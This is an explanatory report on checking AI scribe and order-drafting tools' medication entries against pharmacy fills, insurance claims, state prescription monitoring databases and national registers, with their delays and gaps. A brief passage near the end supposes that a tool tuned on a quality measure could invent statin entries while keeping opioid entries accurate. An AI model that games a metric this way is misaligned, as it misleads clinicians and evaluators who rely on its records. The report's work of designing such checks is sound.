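Blecker, Adhikari and colleagues compared pharmacy fill data linked to the EHR with insurance claims for blood pressure drugs in *Validation of EHR medication fill data obtained through electronic linkage with pharmacies* (2021). They began with 26,679 patients of a large health system who had an active order and an outpatient visit in the last week of August 2019. Of these, 87.5% had at least one fill in the linked data. The comparison with claims covered only 1,501 patients who had a recorded fill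 and whom the team could match to the insurance database.

| | EHR-linked data | Insurance claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with at least one fill | 1,484 (98.9%) | 1,259 (83.9%) |
| Fills recorded | 18,232 | 12,109 |
| Share of all fills found in either source | 94.6% | 62.8% |
| Measured adherence | 42% | 30% |

The two sources had 11,060 fills in common, which is 91.3% of the fills in the insurance data. The adherence figures still differ by 12 percentage points because another 7,172 fills in the linked data had no counterpart in the insurance data. Some patients probably paid cash or had another insurer for part of the time.

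PDC is sensitive to missing fills because each fill can cover many days. If the insurer's data lacked one of our patient's three 90-day fills, his PDC would drop from 88.2% to 58.8%, changing his classification from adherent to nonadherent.

Blecker and colleagues concluded that the linked data are reliable enough for doctors to use when they see patients. That seems fair, since the linked data missed only 1,049 of the fills in the insurer's data. But the higher adherence figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because fills that patients never collected and duplicate records left in the data would also raise it. The two sources aren't fully independent, because the linked data include pharmacy benefit managers' claims records.

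Both figures are also far below the Star Ratings scores of around 80%, but the populations are too different for a comparison to mean much. Blecker's study included patients with an active order, whereas the Star Ratings include only patients who have already filled a drug twice.

Two organisations can get different results from identical claims if their lists of eligible products differ. In February 2025 Clover told CMS that about 4,740 of its members, almost all in the statin measure, were adherent by its own count but below 80% in Acumen's report. Clover attributed the difference to newly marketed versions of common drugs, mostly atorvastatin, whose product codes weren't on Acumen's list. CMS explained that PQA updates the list in February and July and completes it the following February, and that the final scores use the complete list.

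A clinic that calculates PDC during the year could have the same problem. When a pharmacy chain switches to another manufacturer's atorvastatin, an outdated product list can make hundreds of patients seem to stop treatment in the same month.

### Continuity of treatment and AI tools

PDC is a reasonable test for a tool meant to prevent gaps in treatment, such as one that renews prescriptions or reminds patients to ask for a renewal. It could add a measure of adherence to the published agreement figures for Doctronic's pilot in Utah. Researchers could compare PDC over the six months after renewal between patients who renewed through the AI and similar patients who renewed the same drug through a clinic.

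Patients who request a renewal online and pay for it may be more determined to continue treatment than those who wait for an appointment, which could bias the comparison. The AI will also probably look better if Doctronic's patients mostly get 90 days and the clinic's patients mostly get 30, even if both groups take their tablets equally often. Comparing patients with the same days' supply would remove most of this advantage. Pharmacy or network data would be better than one insurer's claims, since some patients pay cash.

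PDC can't show whether a new order was right. A patient who never needed a statin but collects every refill on time scores 100%. So does a patient who collects the wrong dose on time, because the calculation doesn't use the strength of the drug.

PDC is also a poor test of a medication list because it works on groups of drugs. In the diabetes measure, any of seven drug groups counts as coverage. If a scribe lists metformin for a patient who collects only sitagliptin, the patient's PDC can still be 100%. The names and dates of the individual fills would reveal the mistake.

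Fill data alone also can't show whether a statement in a note is accurate. If a scribe writes "takes atorvastatin every day" and the patient's PDC is 95%, the two agree, even though the patient may have told the doctor that half the tablets are still in the cupboard. If the scribe writes that the patient stopped in June but the fills continue until September, the scribe may have misheard the month, or the pharmacy may have kept refilling the prescription automatically.

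## Fill timing, reporting delays and missing fills

When a patient's fills continue after a note records that they stopped a drug, the fill dates can help explain why. Fills exactly 30 days apart suggest the pharmacy was refilling the prescription automatically. Irregular dates are more likely if the patient was still asking for the drug. If the pharmacy later reversed the claims, the patient probably never collected the medicine.

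### Delays, gaps and early refills

The delay between an order and its first fill is usually short. Most of the Duke children who ever filled their prescription did so on the day of the visit. A longer delay can mean that the family hesitated or that the insurer held up the fill. In *Impact of pharmacy channel on adherence to oral oncolytics*, Stokes, Reyes and colleagues (2017) studied 42,366 patients who were starting one of three oral cancer drugs. For 993 of them (2.3%), the insurer refused the first claim but accepted a later one within 90 days. An AI tool that often picked products needing the insurer's prior approval would cause more delays of this kind, even if every order made clinical sense.

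A refill gap is the time between the end of one supply and the next fill. If a patient collects 30 tablets on 1 March and the next 30 on 14 April, the first supply lasts until 30 March and the gap is 14 days.

Clinicians often miss these gaps. *Physician assessments of medication adherence and decisions to intensify medications* compared clinicians' opinions with pharmacy refills for just over 1,000 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Gaps added up to at least 20% of the time for 211 patients, and clinicians recognised only 79 of these patients as nonadherent. They also judged 179 patients with smaller gaps to be nonadherent. So if a note says "taking medication as prescribed" but the refills show gaps, an AI scribe may have correctly recorded the doctor's mistaken opinion.

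Late refills may also be an early warning of nonadherence. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a conference abstract in which patients who were late with their first refill were more likely to become nonadherent. Patients who avoided supplies of 84 days or more had three times the risk of nonadherence of those who used them. Longer supplies raise PDC by themselves, which could explain part of that difference.

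Some early refilling is normal. A patient prescribed one tablet a day who collects 30 every 25 days should have five left over each time, or more than two months' supply over a year. PDC doesn't show this surplus. The patient may be stockpiling tablets, losing them or taking more than the label directs.

Refill timing can also help check a dose change that appears only in a note. Suppose a patient has a prescription for one tablet a day, and the scribe writes that the doctor told him to take half a tablet. If nobody changes the prescription, 30 tablets should now last about 60 days. If the doctor actually said two tablets, the patient will run out after 15 days. A single interval between refills is weak evidence because people skip doses and pharmacies refill on schedules, but several intervals of about 60 days would support the note.

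### Fills after the doctor stops a drug

Stopping a drug in the EHR doesn't necessarily stop the pharmacy from supplying it. The prescription may still have refills, and for years clinics had to phone or fax the pharmacy to cancel them. CancelRx is an electronic message that does this automatically. Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, describe how it works at UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin:

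1. The prescriber marks the drug as discontinued in the EHR.
2. Unless the prescriber opts out, the EHR sends a cancellation through Surescripts, with the electronic identifier of the original prescription.
3. The pharmacy's software looks for that prescription and deactivates it.
4. If the software finds no match, pharmacy staff can search for the prescription by hand.
5. If Surescripts can't deliver the message, it alerts the clinic, and staff contact the pharmacy themselves.

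The main study of CancelRx's effect comes from Johns Hopkins. *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (Pitts, Olson and colleagues, 2023) followed 53,298 electronic prescriptions that clinicians had discontinued in the EHR and counted how many the pharmacies still sold to the patient between one minute and six months later. The figure was 2,162 of 27,171 (8.0%) before CancelRx and 369 of 26,127 (1.4%) afterwards. The drop was immediate and lasted through the following year.

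The 8.0% figure is a useful baseline because no AI tool was involved. In a clinic that sends no cancellations, roughly one in twelve stopped prescriptions might be sold again, even if every stop date in the EHR is correct. The 1.4% figure is probably too low for other settings, because all the pharmacies in the study belonged to the health system. Even within that system, about 14% of the discontinued prescriptions produced no CancelRx transaction.

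UW Health's results also favor CancelRx, although the exact size of the improvement is doubtful. Watterson and colleagues studied controlled drugs and counted a cancellation as successful if the pharmacy's system also showed the drug as discontinued within 72 hours. Using a statistical model, they estimated that CancelRx raised the success rate by 77.7 percentage points. But about 30% of cancellations were already succeeding just before the change, so a rise that large would take the rate above 100%. The improvement was clearly large, but the pharmacies were again affiliated with the health system.

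A cancellation can fail because the original prescription was on paper or because the pharmacy may not have switched the function on. Pharmacists in *CancelRx implementation* also mentioned prescriptions that had moved to another pharmacy or were written more than five years earlier. In that study, researchers watched pharmacy staff handle 59 discontinuations three months after the switch to CancelRx, 11 of which still arrived by other means.

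Dose changes reach pharmacies less reliably than outright stops. In *Ambulatory Medication Change Workflows' Effect on Communication to Pharmacies* (2025), Pitts, Thomas and colleagues tried five ways of recording a change in a test copy of the EHR. With the default settings, only the "change" function cancelled the old prescription in a single step at both the health system's own pharmacies and outside ones. The effects of "reorder" and "adjust sig" (which edits the directions) depended on who owned the pharmacy. "Taking differently" sent neither a cancellation nor a new prescription to any pharmacy.

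When an AI tool drafts a dose change, the function it uses affects what the pharmacy does next. If it records "half a tablet a day" as "taking differently", the pharmacy will keep supplying the medicine with the old directions, and those fills would appear to contradict a correct entry.

CancelRx can also stop a drug that the patient needs. Pitts, Yang and Woodroof (2022), in *The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety*, found that it led to some unintentional cancellations. Suppose a patient says he stopped his metformin for a week, and a tool proposes removing it from the medication list. If the doctor accepts the removal by mistake, the EHR may send the pharmacy a cancellation. The fills then stop because of the error, so the pharmacy's records match it. Anyone checking stop dates should therefore find out whether the fills ended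 before or after the cancellation.

### From a paid claim to a settled record

A newly paid claim is provisional, because the pharmacy may still reverse it. Suppose a pharmacy bills for atorvastatin on Monday, the patient never comes, and the pharmacy reverses the claim two weeks later. A copy of the claims data made that Friday would show a statin that the patient never received. If an AI tool had drafted the order by mistake and the patient refused the medicine because of the mistake, the early copy would appear to confirm that the order was correct.

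A reversal isn't always final either. In the cancer drug study, 701 patients had their first claim reversed and no paid claim for the drug in the next 90 days, which Stokes and colleagues call abandonment. A larger group of 993 got the drug after an initial refusal, so a check that stopped at the first reversal would have misclassified more than half of the patients in the two groups. The proportions would probably be different for a statin, because cancer drugs are expensive, insurers often question them, and patients have strong reasons to keep trying to get them.

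Late claims and reversals affect the count in opposite directions. In this hypothetical example, a clinic writes 1,000 orders in August and extracts the claims three times:

| Date of extract | Orders with a paid claim | Changes since the last extract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September | 760 | – |
| 1 October | 750 | 60 late claims added, 70 reversals removed |
| 1 November | 752 | 5 added, 3 removed |

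The total barely changes in September, but 130 orders change status. The first extract may be enough to estimate an overall fill rate, but a clinic that wants to know which AI-drafted orders went unfilled should wait for the September data.

Comparing periods before and after a tool is introduced has a related problem, because the earlier claims have had a year or more to settle while the latest are only weeks old. The tool's orders will look better than they are if many reversals are still to come, and worse if many claims have not yet arrived. Extracting the claims for both periods after the same wait, for example 90 days after the end of each month, avoids most of this.

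The wait should be longer when the data pass through more organisations. For Medicare's drug benefit, the PBM passes the claim to the plan, which then sends Medicare a summary called a prescription drug event (PDE) record. In April 2025, CMS wrote deadlines for these records into federal regulations. A plan may still need to correct or delete a record it submitted on time if the claim is reversed.

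Medicare sends claims files to accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost and quality of their Medicare patients' care. CMS's guide to these files is the *Claim and Claim Line Feed (CCLF) Information Packet (IP)* (2024). The files can include care from many unrelated providers, which a clinic's EHR often lacks, but the organisations get them only after Medicare has received and prepared the claims.

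*Comparison of measures of medication adherence from pharmacy dispensing and insurer claims data* (Fontanet, Choudhry and colleagues, 2022) notes that programmes to improve adherence rely on insurers' claims even though the data arrive late and are incomplete. A health system can measure the delay in its own data by saving the date each record first appears and comparing it with the fill date. If it takes 40 days for 95% of claims to arrive, for example, it is too early to check last week's orders.

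### Fills that never appear in an insurer's claims

Waiting doesn't help if the pharmacy never sent the insurer a claim. Researchers began to worry about this in 2006, when large chains started selling common generics for about $4 or $5 a month. Patients could pay in cash, often less than their copayment.

Zhu and colleagues looked for missing claims in Indiana in 2012 by comparing 48,060 patients with type 2 diabetes across 14 pharmacy chains, some with low-cost programmes and some without. The cheap drugs made up 71.7% of recorded diabetes fills at the chains with programmes and 66.1% at the others. If cash sales were replacing claims, patients at the low-cost chains should have had fewer recorded fills of these drugs. They also found no sudden drop when the programmes began.

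This is reassuring, but the study could have underestimated the problem because it included only patients with at least three recorded fills. That excluded anyone who always paid cash and left no records.

Cepeda, Fife and colleagues (2017) tested this more directly in *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases*. They linked a database of commercial insurance claims to a pharmacy database that covered 88% of US retail dispensing, regardless of how the patient paid. Of 6.6 million fills in the pharmacy database from 2014–15, 25% were missing from the claims. The fills were for opioids, diuretics, blood thinners and antiplatelet drugs, which also help prevent clots.

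Cash explained much less of the gap than the researchers expected:

| Who paid for the missing fills | Share |
| --- | --- |
| A commercial insurer | 60% |
| Medicare | 24% |
| The patient | 14% |
| Medicaid | 2% |

Almost half of the missing fills in the first row belonged to patients with more than one insurance plan. The second plan had presumably paid, so the first had no claim. Another 12% of that row involved vouchers, discount cards, assistance programmes or workers' compensation. Roughly a quarter of all the missing fills still have no obvious explanation. Errors in linking the two databases could account for some of them.

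The two studies' findings can be reconciled. Missing cash fills were only about 3% of all the fills Cepeda and colleagues examined, a gap that would have been hard to detect with the Indiana method. Age made a much bigger difference. Among people aged 65 or over, 40% had no matching claims, mainly because Medicare was paying. A clinic that checks its older patients' records against one commercial insurer's data would therefore find many correct medication entries with no matching claims.

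These figures are too old to use as current estimates. Drug makers now sell some medicines, including weight-loss injections, directly to patients for cash, and the federal website TrumpRx points patients to manufacturers' cash prices. The share of missing fills could be quite different for a weight-loss drug that many insurers don't cover than for a generic diuretic. A health system can estimate this share for each drug by taking its own patients' fills from a medication history network and counting how many have no claim.

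A network can capture many of these purchases, because pharmacies also send it their cash sales.

| How the patient got the medicine | Insurer's claims | Medication history network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-cost generic programme | Usually, if the pharmacy has the patient's insurance on file | Yes, if the pharmacy reports |
| Cash, including patients without insurance | Usually missing | Yes, if the pharmacy reports cash sales |
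| Discount card or voucher | Often missing | Yes, if the pharmacy reports these sales |
| Second insurer, Medicare or Medicaid | Missing from the first insurer's data | Usually, from the pharmacy or the other payer |
| Direct sale by the manufacturer | Usually missing | Only if the pharmacy that ships it reports |
| Free sample from a clinic | Missing | Missing |

Blecker and colleagues found that the difference can be large, but pharmacy data are more complete only if they come from enough pharmacies.

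Australia's national claims data cover subsidised medicines from every pharmacy in the country. In *Integrating Pharmacy and Registry Data Strengthens Clinical Assessments of Patient Adherence*, Serhal, Armour and colleagues (2022) compared these claims with individual pharmacies' records for 289 people with poorly controlled asthma. The average proportion of days covered (PDC) was 42% in the pharmacy records and 56% in the national claims. Among patients who seemed to use more than one pharmacy, the figures were 35% and 67%.

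That second gap is partly circular because the claims didn't identify the pharmacy, so the researchers inferred that patients used several pharmacies when the two sets of records disagreed. Still, a single pharmacy can't report what another one supplied. But pharmacy records include the doctor's dosing directions, which the national claims lack, so the researchers had to assume a standard dose when using the claims alone. When they combined the national fill dates with the pharmacies' directions, average PDC dropped from 56% to 52%, which suggests that some patients' prescribed doses were higher than the standard.

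### Supplied but not taken

Some researchers check fill data by asking patients what they take. *Disagreement between pharmacy claims and direct interview to identify patients with non-adherence* (Haff et al., 2023) used a trial of people with poorly controlled conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to claims data, 1,069 of them had fills covering less than 80% of days. A clinical pharmacist then interviewed them by phone and confirmed nonadherence in 646 (60.4%).

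For the other 423, the commonest reasons for the disagreement were:

- paying cash or using other insurance (36.6%);
- stopping the drug or changing treatment (32.8%);
- having recently become adherent (26.7%).

Low PDC was misleading for about four in ten of these patients, often because of fills missing from the claims. The study can't show how many people collect a medicine but don't take it, because everyone in it had low PDC.

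*Patient-reported adherence to statin therapy, barriers to adherence, and perceptions of cardiovascular risk* comes closer to answering that question. In this survey, 15.3% of patients with a statin PDC above 80% reported at least one of three kinds of nonadherence in the past year. These were not filling a new prescription, stopping refills, and splitting or skipping pills without the doctor's advice. Only the last leaves a full fill record, so the 15.3% isn't a precise estimate of how often patients fill their prescriptions but don't take all the pills. Across all the patients surveyed, splitting or skipping pills was the most common of the three.

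Only 28.5% of the patients who split or skipped pills had told their doctor. An AI scribe can't record what the patient never mentions, so the transcript and note can be accurate, and every fill on time, even when the patient takes half the tablets.

Patients can also overstate how much they take. *Effects of a person-centred, nurse-led follow-up programme on adherence to prescribed medication* reports a Swedish trial in people who had had surgery for narrowed leg arteries. In one group, 92% reported high adherence to their cholesterol drugs, compared with 57% according to the national dispensing register. Some of the patients in Haff's study may have exaggerated too, although a specific explanation such as paying cash is easier to verify than a general assurance that they take their medication.

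### Delays and errors by source

Missing fills make correct EHR entries look false, while extra fills, such as claims that a pharmacy later reverses, make mistaken orders look confirmed. The table shows which of these errors to expect from each source. A fill record from any source can also overstate what the patient took.

| Source | Typical delay | Main omissions | Direction of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
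| Newly processed claims | Seconds, but provisional until any reversal | Cash, many discount-card sales, other insurers | Too many fills at first, because some will be reversed; too few for patients who pay another way |
| Insurer's settled file | Longer, because the PBM must pass on the claims and any reversals | The same | Too few fills |
| Medicare drug event data | Longer again, because the plan must also report to Medicare | Fills outside Medicare's drug benefit | Too few fills, especially in recent months |
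| Claims files for accountable care organisations | After Medicare has received and prepared the data | Fills outside Medicare's drug benefit; patients not assigned to the organisation | Too few fills, especially in recent months |
| Medication history network, seen through the EHR | A day or so for some pharmacies to report, then until an appointment or other event prompts the EHR to ask | Samples, pharmacies that don't report, failed patient matches | Mostly too few fills; too many if duplicates or uncollected fills remain |
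| One pharmacy's own records | Same day | Every other pharmacy | Too few fills for patients who use several |
| Asking the patient | Until someone asks | Whatever the patient forgets or prefers not to mention | Usually overstates how much the patient takes |

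## Prescription monitoring programmes for controlled drugs

Controlled drugs are medicines the federal government restricts because people can misuse them or become dependent on them. Pharmacies must report the controlled drugs they dispense to a prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP), a state database that doctors and pharmacists can search before they prescribe or supply more. PDMP records can therefore include cash purchases, which are often missing from insurers' claims.

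Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I covers drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II includes oxycodone, morphine and stimulants such as Adderall. Testosterone is in Schedule III, Xanax and Valium are in Schedule IV, and some cough syrups are in Schedule V. State laws differ on which drugs pharmacies must report, but they typically cover Schedules II to IV, according to the Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Prescription Monitoring Program* (2022). California and Washington add Schedule V.

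### What the pharmacy reports

California's database is called CURES. The state's statute, as published by FindLaw in January 2025, requires any pharmacy, clinic or other dispenser to report each prescription within one working day of releasing the drug to the patient. The report includes:

- the patient's name, address, gender and birth date;
- the prescriber's and the pharmacy's licence and identification numbers;
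- the pharmacy's prescription number, the product code and the quantity;
- the number of refills ordered, and whether this fill is one of them;
- the date of the prescription and the date of dispensing;
- a diagnosis code, if available.

The statute makes no exception for patients who pay cash, so CURES should include the cash fills that are missing from claims data. This is its main advantage over claims.

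Doctors who search CURES get a slightly different set of fields. The California Department of Justice's *Final Regulation Text* lists the days' supply, date filled, date sold and payment method, but not the diagnosis or the date of the prescription. Neither list includes the clinic's order number, which is also missing from claims.

Matching the patient can also go wrong. CURES creates a separate profile for each combination of first name, last name, birth date and address. A patient who moves may therefore have two profiles, and the doctor has to select both from a list of possible matches. If the doctor selects only the newer one, the older fills will be missing and a correct entry in the EHR could look false.

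### Late and incomplete reports

Washington also gives pharmacies one business day to report. When the state auditor's office checked a month of records from spring 2022, it found that about 25% had arrived late and about 4% were at least three days late. These delays matter to a doctor who is about to prescribe, but much less to someone checking AI-drafted orders two months later.

The audit also found a bigger problem for such a check, which is that the "date sold" was missing from 28% of records, so the state couldn't tell whether or when those patients received the drug. State law counted the deadline from "distributing" the drug, while the health department's rules said "dispensing", which pharmacists could take to mean either preparing the medicine or handing it over.

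The database also rejects records with errors until the pharmacy corrects them. About 12,000 of the past year's 12 million records (0.1%) remained uncorrected. Roughly half of these came from eight pharmacies, and one pharmacy had about 2,800 in a single month. A clinic whose patients mostly used that pharmacy could have found a whole month of fills missing.

In June 2022, 18% of Washington's licensed pharmacies had a waiver from reporting to the state's prescription database because they said they dispensed no drugs that the state required them to report. The health department didn't verify this. No one routinely compared pharmacies' own files with the database either, so the number of fills missing from it is unknown.

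### Opioid records before and after surgery

*Trust but Verify* (Pujari, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared one California trauma centre's EHR with CURES for 369 adults who had surgery for a broken bone between July 2018 and May 2019. For each period, the study recorded whether each source showed an opioid prescription.

| Period | Opioid in the EHR | Opioid in CURES | EHR only | CURES only | Sources disagree |
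| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days before surgery | 143 | 75 | 98 | 30 | 34.7% |
| Days 0–30 after | 367 | 285 | 83 | 1 | 22.8% |
| Days 31–60 | 142 | 84 | 93 | 35 | 34.7% |
| Days 61–90 | 83 | 60 | 51 | 28 | 21.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 41.0% for the last period, but its own counts (79 of 369 patients) give 21.4%.

The disagreement rate is a little misleading, because patients with no opioid in either source count as agreement. Among patients with an opioid in the EHR, CURES confirmed it for 77% in the first month after surgery, but for only 31% before surgery, 35% in the second month after it and 39% in the third.

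This pattern makes sense if the EHR contained mostly new orders just after surgery and more outdated entries at other times. Pujari and colleagues suggest two explanations, unfilled prescriptions and medication lists that had not been updated. Leftover tablets could also explain some of the later mismatches. A patient who filled a prescription on day 10 and was still taking occasional tablets on day 40 might correctly have an opioid on the list without a second fill.

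The opposite error was less common, but 30 of the 75 patients with an opioid in CURES before surgery had none in the EHR. The share could be higher in an ordinary clinic, because the study excluded patients first treated for the fracture by another provider, partly to avoid outside prescriptions.

The yes-or-no comparison also counted the two sources as agreeing when the EHR listed the wrong opioid or dose. It could count them as disagreeing when both were correct, because Pujari's team dated the CURES records by when the patient filled the prescription, not when the doctor wrote it. If a doctor wrote a prescription on day 29 and the patient filled it on day 32, the sources could disagree in two periods.

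If an AI scribe had copied these patients' medication lists into their admission notes, most of the opioids listed would have had no recent fill in CURES, even though the scribe had not invented any of them.

### Calculating a daily opioid dose

Even genuine prescriptions can be hard to interpret. In *Complexities and approaches for deriving longitudinal daily morphine milligram equivalents*, Chang, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the daily opioid intake of 525 patients with chronic pain who were in a trial at Duke, the University of North Carolina and Vanderbilt. They used EHR orders, partly because the patients had different insurers and PDMP data were too restricted.

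The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the quantity by the number of tablets a day to get the days' supply.
2. Multiply the daily amount in milligrams by a conversion factor (1.5 for oxycodone) to get the equivalent dose of morphine.
3. Add up the doses of all the prescriptions that cover the same day.
4. Average the daily totals over 90 days.

The team had 16,071 prescriptions left after removing cancelled and irrelevant ones. In 16.9% of them, the dosing frequency or the quantity was missing, so the team assumed a 30-day supply. That assumption can change the calculated dose a lot. For example, an order for 60 tablets with no frequency is counted as two a day, which is double the correct dose if the doctor meant one. For the 59.5% of prescriptions written for use "as needed", the team assumed patients took the maximum.

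The team removed another 1,207 prescriptions. Of these, 126 lacked essential information, and the other 1,081 were apparent duplicates or faulty entries.

Duplicates were hard to identify because pharmacies can't refill prescriptions for Schedule II drugs. Doctors therefore sometimes write two or three 30-day prescriptions on the same day for the patient to fill one after another. If three prescriptions have the same start date in the EHR, the patient appears to take a triple dose for a month and then nothing for two. Chang and colleagues looked for those gaps and moved 320 start dates, with doctors reviewing the unclear cases.

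An AI tool that drafts orders could produce either pattern, by correctly preparing a series of three prescriptions or by mistakenly drafting the same one three times. A PDMP would be very useful for distinguishing the two, because a series should lead to three fills about a month apart, while accidental duplicates would probably lead to one. It would also show which prescriptions were never filled, whereas Chang's team had to assume that patients filled every prescription.

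### Controlled drugs that the database misses

When a California resident fills a prescription in Nevada, the record goes into Nevada's database. States can share these records through a data hub if they have the right agreements. A doctor in another state can search CURES, California's database, through their own state's programme only if both that programme and the hub have an agreement with the California Department of Justice. A clinic near a state border should therefore find out which states its searches include before it treats a missing fill as suspicious.

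A PDMP record may not show that a patient takes methadone. When a doctor prescribes it for pain, an ordinary pharmacy dispenses it and reports the fill, but patients with opioid addiction usually get it directly from a treatment programme. Since 2020, federal confidentiality rules have allowed these programmes to report to a state database if state law requires it, but only with the patient's written consent. One of the AI drafts at Davis wrongly stated that a patient was on methadone. An empty PDMP record would have done little to expose that mistake, because a patient who gets methadone from a treatment programme may also have an empty record.

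States can't compel federal pharmacies, such as the military's, to report the controlled drugs they dispense. Some report anyway, so coverage depends on the agency and the state. No database records a tablet that a patient borrowed from a relative. If the patient mentions it and an AI scribe writes it down, the note will be correct and may be the only record of that tablet.

### Access for treatment and for audits

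Even if a database is complete, a health system can check AI-written entries against it only where the rules allow that use. These rules are quite different in California and Washington.

In California, a doctor may look up a patient in CURES to treat them or to meet the legal duty to consult the database. The search can go back 24 months. If the patient is new and has only booked an appointment, the doctor must wait until seven days before the appointment to search. The regulations also require doctors to use the information for the purpose for which they requested it.

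A copy of the CURES report can go into the patient's medical record, where state law protects it as medical information. But under the statute's section on access, also published by FindLaw, the company that operates the EHR may use CURES data only to deliver them to the doctor or pharmacist, unless other privacy law authorises other uses. That probably rules out using the data to tune an AI tool.

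A Californian health system can't simply check 5,000 AI-drafted notes against the state's prescription monitoring database. The EHR may send automated queries, but each one must be for a particular doctor and comply with the restrictions on that doctor's access. Researchers can apply for data without names, but they couldn't match it to individual charts. For data with names, the California Department of Justice requires each patient's written consent. The statute has a separate route for the University of California. Requiring consent could bias an audit, because patients who get opioids from several doctors may be the least willing to agree.

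Washington's statute is more open to audits. It lets licensed health facilities and groups of five or more prescribers or dispensers receive data for quality improvement. The health department must provide information about the organisation and its prescribers at least every quarter, provided that the organisation uses it only internally. The information cannot be the sole basis for disciplining a doctor. The department decides the exact contents in consultation with the state's hospital and medical associations, so the reports may not be detailed enough to match single orders to fills. Researchers can use data with patients' names without the individual consent that California requires, but they need approval from a state review board and a data-sharing agreement.

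The hospital and medical associations already use Washington's data to send doctors reports on their opioid prescribing. One measure counts how often a doctor prescribes more than seven days of opioids to adults with acute pain who have had no opioids in the previous 105 days. Rewriting a note can't improve this score, although a tool could improve it by drafting shorter prescriptions, which would also mean that patients received fewer tablets.

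In 2022, hospitals in Washington could get prescription monitoring data on their own prescribers, but the law still didn't allow the Office of the Washington State Auditor to see identifiable records. The office therefore couldn't find out which pharmacies kept reporting late.

### Use with AI-written entries

A PDMP can be a strong check on an individual patient's record. If an AI scribe writes that a Californian takes Xanax every night, but CURES (California's PDMP) and the neighbouring states' PDMPs show no fill in the past 24 months, the patient probably has no current prescription for it.

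CURES can also help doctors find orders they never meant to sign. It can list every patient for whom they are recorded as the prescriber. If a name on the list is unfamiliar, the cause might be a forged prescription, a pharmacy's data-entry error or an order that a tool drafted and the doctor signed without reading.

Notes that mention the database can also be checked against its search records. A scribe might add "CURES reviewed, no concerns" to every opioid visit because doctors usually write it. Each search through an EHR sends CURES the date, the time, the patient's details and the user's identity, and patients can ask who has accessed their history. If no search was recorded, the sentence is probably false. But a recorded search doesn't prove that the doctor read the result, since the EHR may have sent the query automatically.

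The main limitation of PDMPs is that they usually cover few of the medicines in chronic-care measures, because statins, blood pressure drugs and most antidepressants aren't controlled drugs. Maryland's programme also collects records of non-controlled drugs, but California's and Washington's have no statin fills to compare with an entry in a medication record. Programmes limited to controlled drugs wouldn't help with Utah's Doctronic pilot either, because it excludes those drugs.

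A tool's accuracy with opioids may indicate how often it makes ordinary mistakes with statins, since a scribe that mishears one drug name can mishear another. It is a much poorer guide to gaming. Adding Xanax to a medication list does not improve a CMS347 score, so a tool tuned on that measure could list every controlled drug correctly, as checked against the PDMP, and still invent statin entries.

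## Who controls the dispensing record

A California clinic can't edit the state's record of a Xanax fill. Records of statin fills are often closer to home, because the clinic's owner may also run the pharmacy, pay the claim or keep the database that an evaluator later uses to judge the AI tool. Three questions help to work out how independent a dispensing record is:

- Who can create or change it?
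- Who gains if it shows more fills or better adherence?
- Who holds the copy that the evaluator uses?

### Six sources compared

| Source | Who can create or change the record | Who gains from more fills or better adherence | Who holds the copy for evaluation | Independence from the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent pharmacy | The pharmacy's staff and software | The pharmacy, which earns money on each sale | A payer or medication history network | Strong |
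| Hospital-owned pharmacy | Employees of the health system | The health system, through sales and quality scores | Often the health system; payers hold the claims | Weak, unless a payer supplies the claims |
| Kaiser Permanente | Its own pharmacies | Its health plan, through quality scores, although the plan also pays for the drugs | Kaiser; CMS also has a copy for Medicare members | Weak for internal checks, better with CMS's copy |
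| Insurer that owns clinics and pharmacies | The insurer's sister companies | The parent company | The parent company; CMS also has a copy for Medicare members | Weak for its own clinics, better with CMS's copy |
| State PDMP | Pharmacies that dispense controlled drugs | Pharmacies, through sales | The state | Strong, but only for controlled drugs |
| Swedish national register | Every pharmacy in the country | Pharmacies, through sales | A national authority | Strong |

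An independent pharmacy has a reason to refill prescriptions early and often, and some payers reward pharmacies for their patients' adherence. But the pharmacy gains nothing when a clinic's AI scribe adds statins to medication lists, so its records are good evidence against false entries in those lists.

When a health system owns its pharmacy, fills can become less informative even if every record is accurate. Suppose the system installs an order-drafting tool in March, and its pharmacy starts refilling statins automatically the same month. Orders and fills both rise, and the rise in fills makes it look as if the tool improved care. Looking separately at patients who use outside pharmacies would show whether their fills rose too.

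Kaiser Permanente combines a health plan, hospitals, doctors' groups and pharmacies. Its incentives are mixed, because a needless fill costs the plan money while a higher adherence score can improve its Star Rating. An integrated system like this can use an order number to track a prescription from the clinic to the pharmacy, whereas UCSF had to infer that link for outside pharmacies. The fills that are easiest to match are therefore often the least independent, because the same organization prescribes and dispenses the drug.

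A single company can own an insurer, pharmacies and clinics. CVS Health, for example, owns the insurer Aetna, the CVS pharmacy chain, the PBM CVS Caremark and Oak Street Health, a chain of primary care clinics it bought in 2023. If a patient saw an Oak Street doctor and filled the prescription at CVS, and Aetna paid through Caremark, the order, the fill and the claim would all come from CVS Health subsidiaries. Walgreens, too, controlled its own PBM until 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States*, a lawsuit against the chain.

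Medicare's rules provide some protection, because every year a drug plan must attest that the fill records it sends to CMS are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Misrepresentation can lead to a civil or criminal case. The company still supplies the data, but editing its own copy doesn't change the one CMS holds.

A state prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) also depends on the dispensers that report to it. If a hospital's own pharmacy reported a false fill, it would enter the state's database like any other record. But the clinic's AI tool has no access to that database, and the state gains nothing from the clinic's score.

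Sweden's register has the widest coverage of the six. *Non-adherence to drug therapy and drug acquisition costs in a national population* (Hovstadius and Petersson, 2011) reports that pharmacies must submit data to the register, and that it has covered outpatient prescriptions from every Swedish pharmacy since July 2005. A personal identification number links each fill to a patient, which avoids most of the trouble that name and address changes cause in California. The register leaves out medicines that hospitals give to inpatients and those that people buy without a prescription, which together made up 18% of all medicines in 2006, measured in standard daily doses. Hovstadius and Petersson had no information on how much doctors had prescribed, so a Swedish evaluator would still need the clinic's orders.

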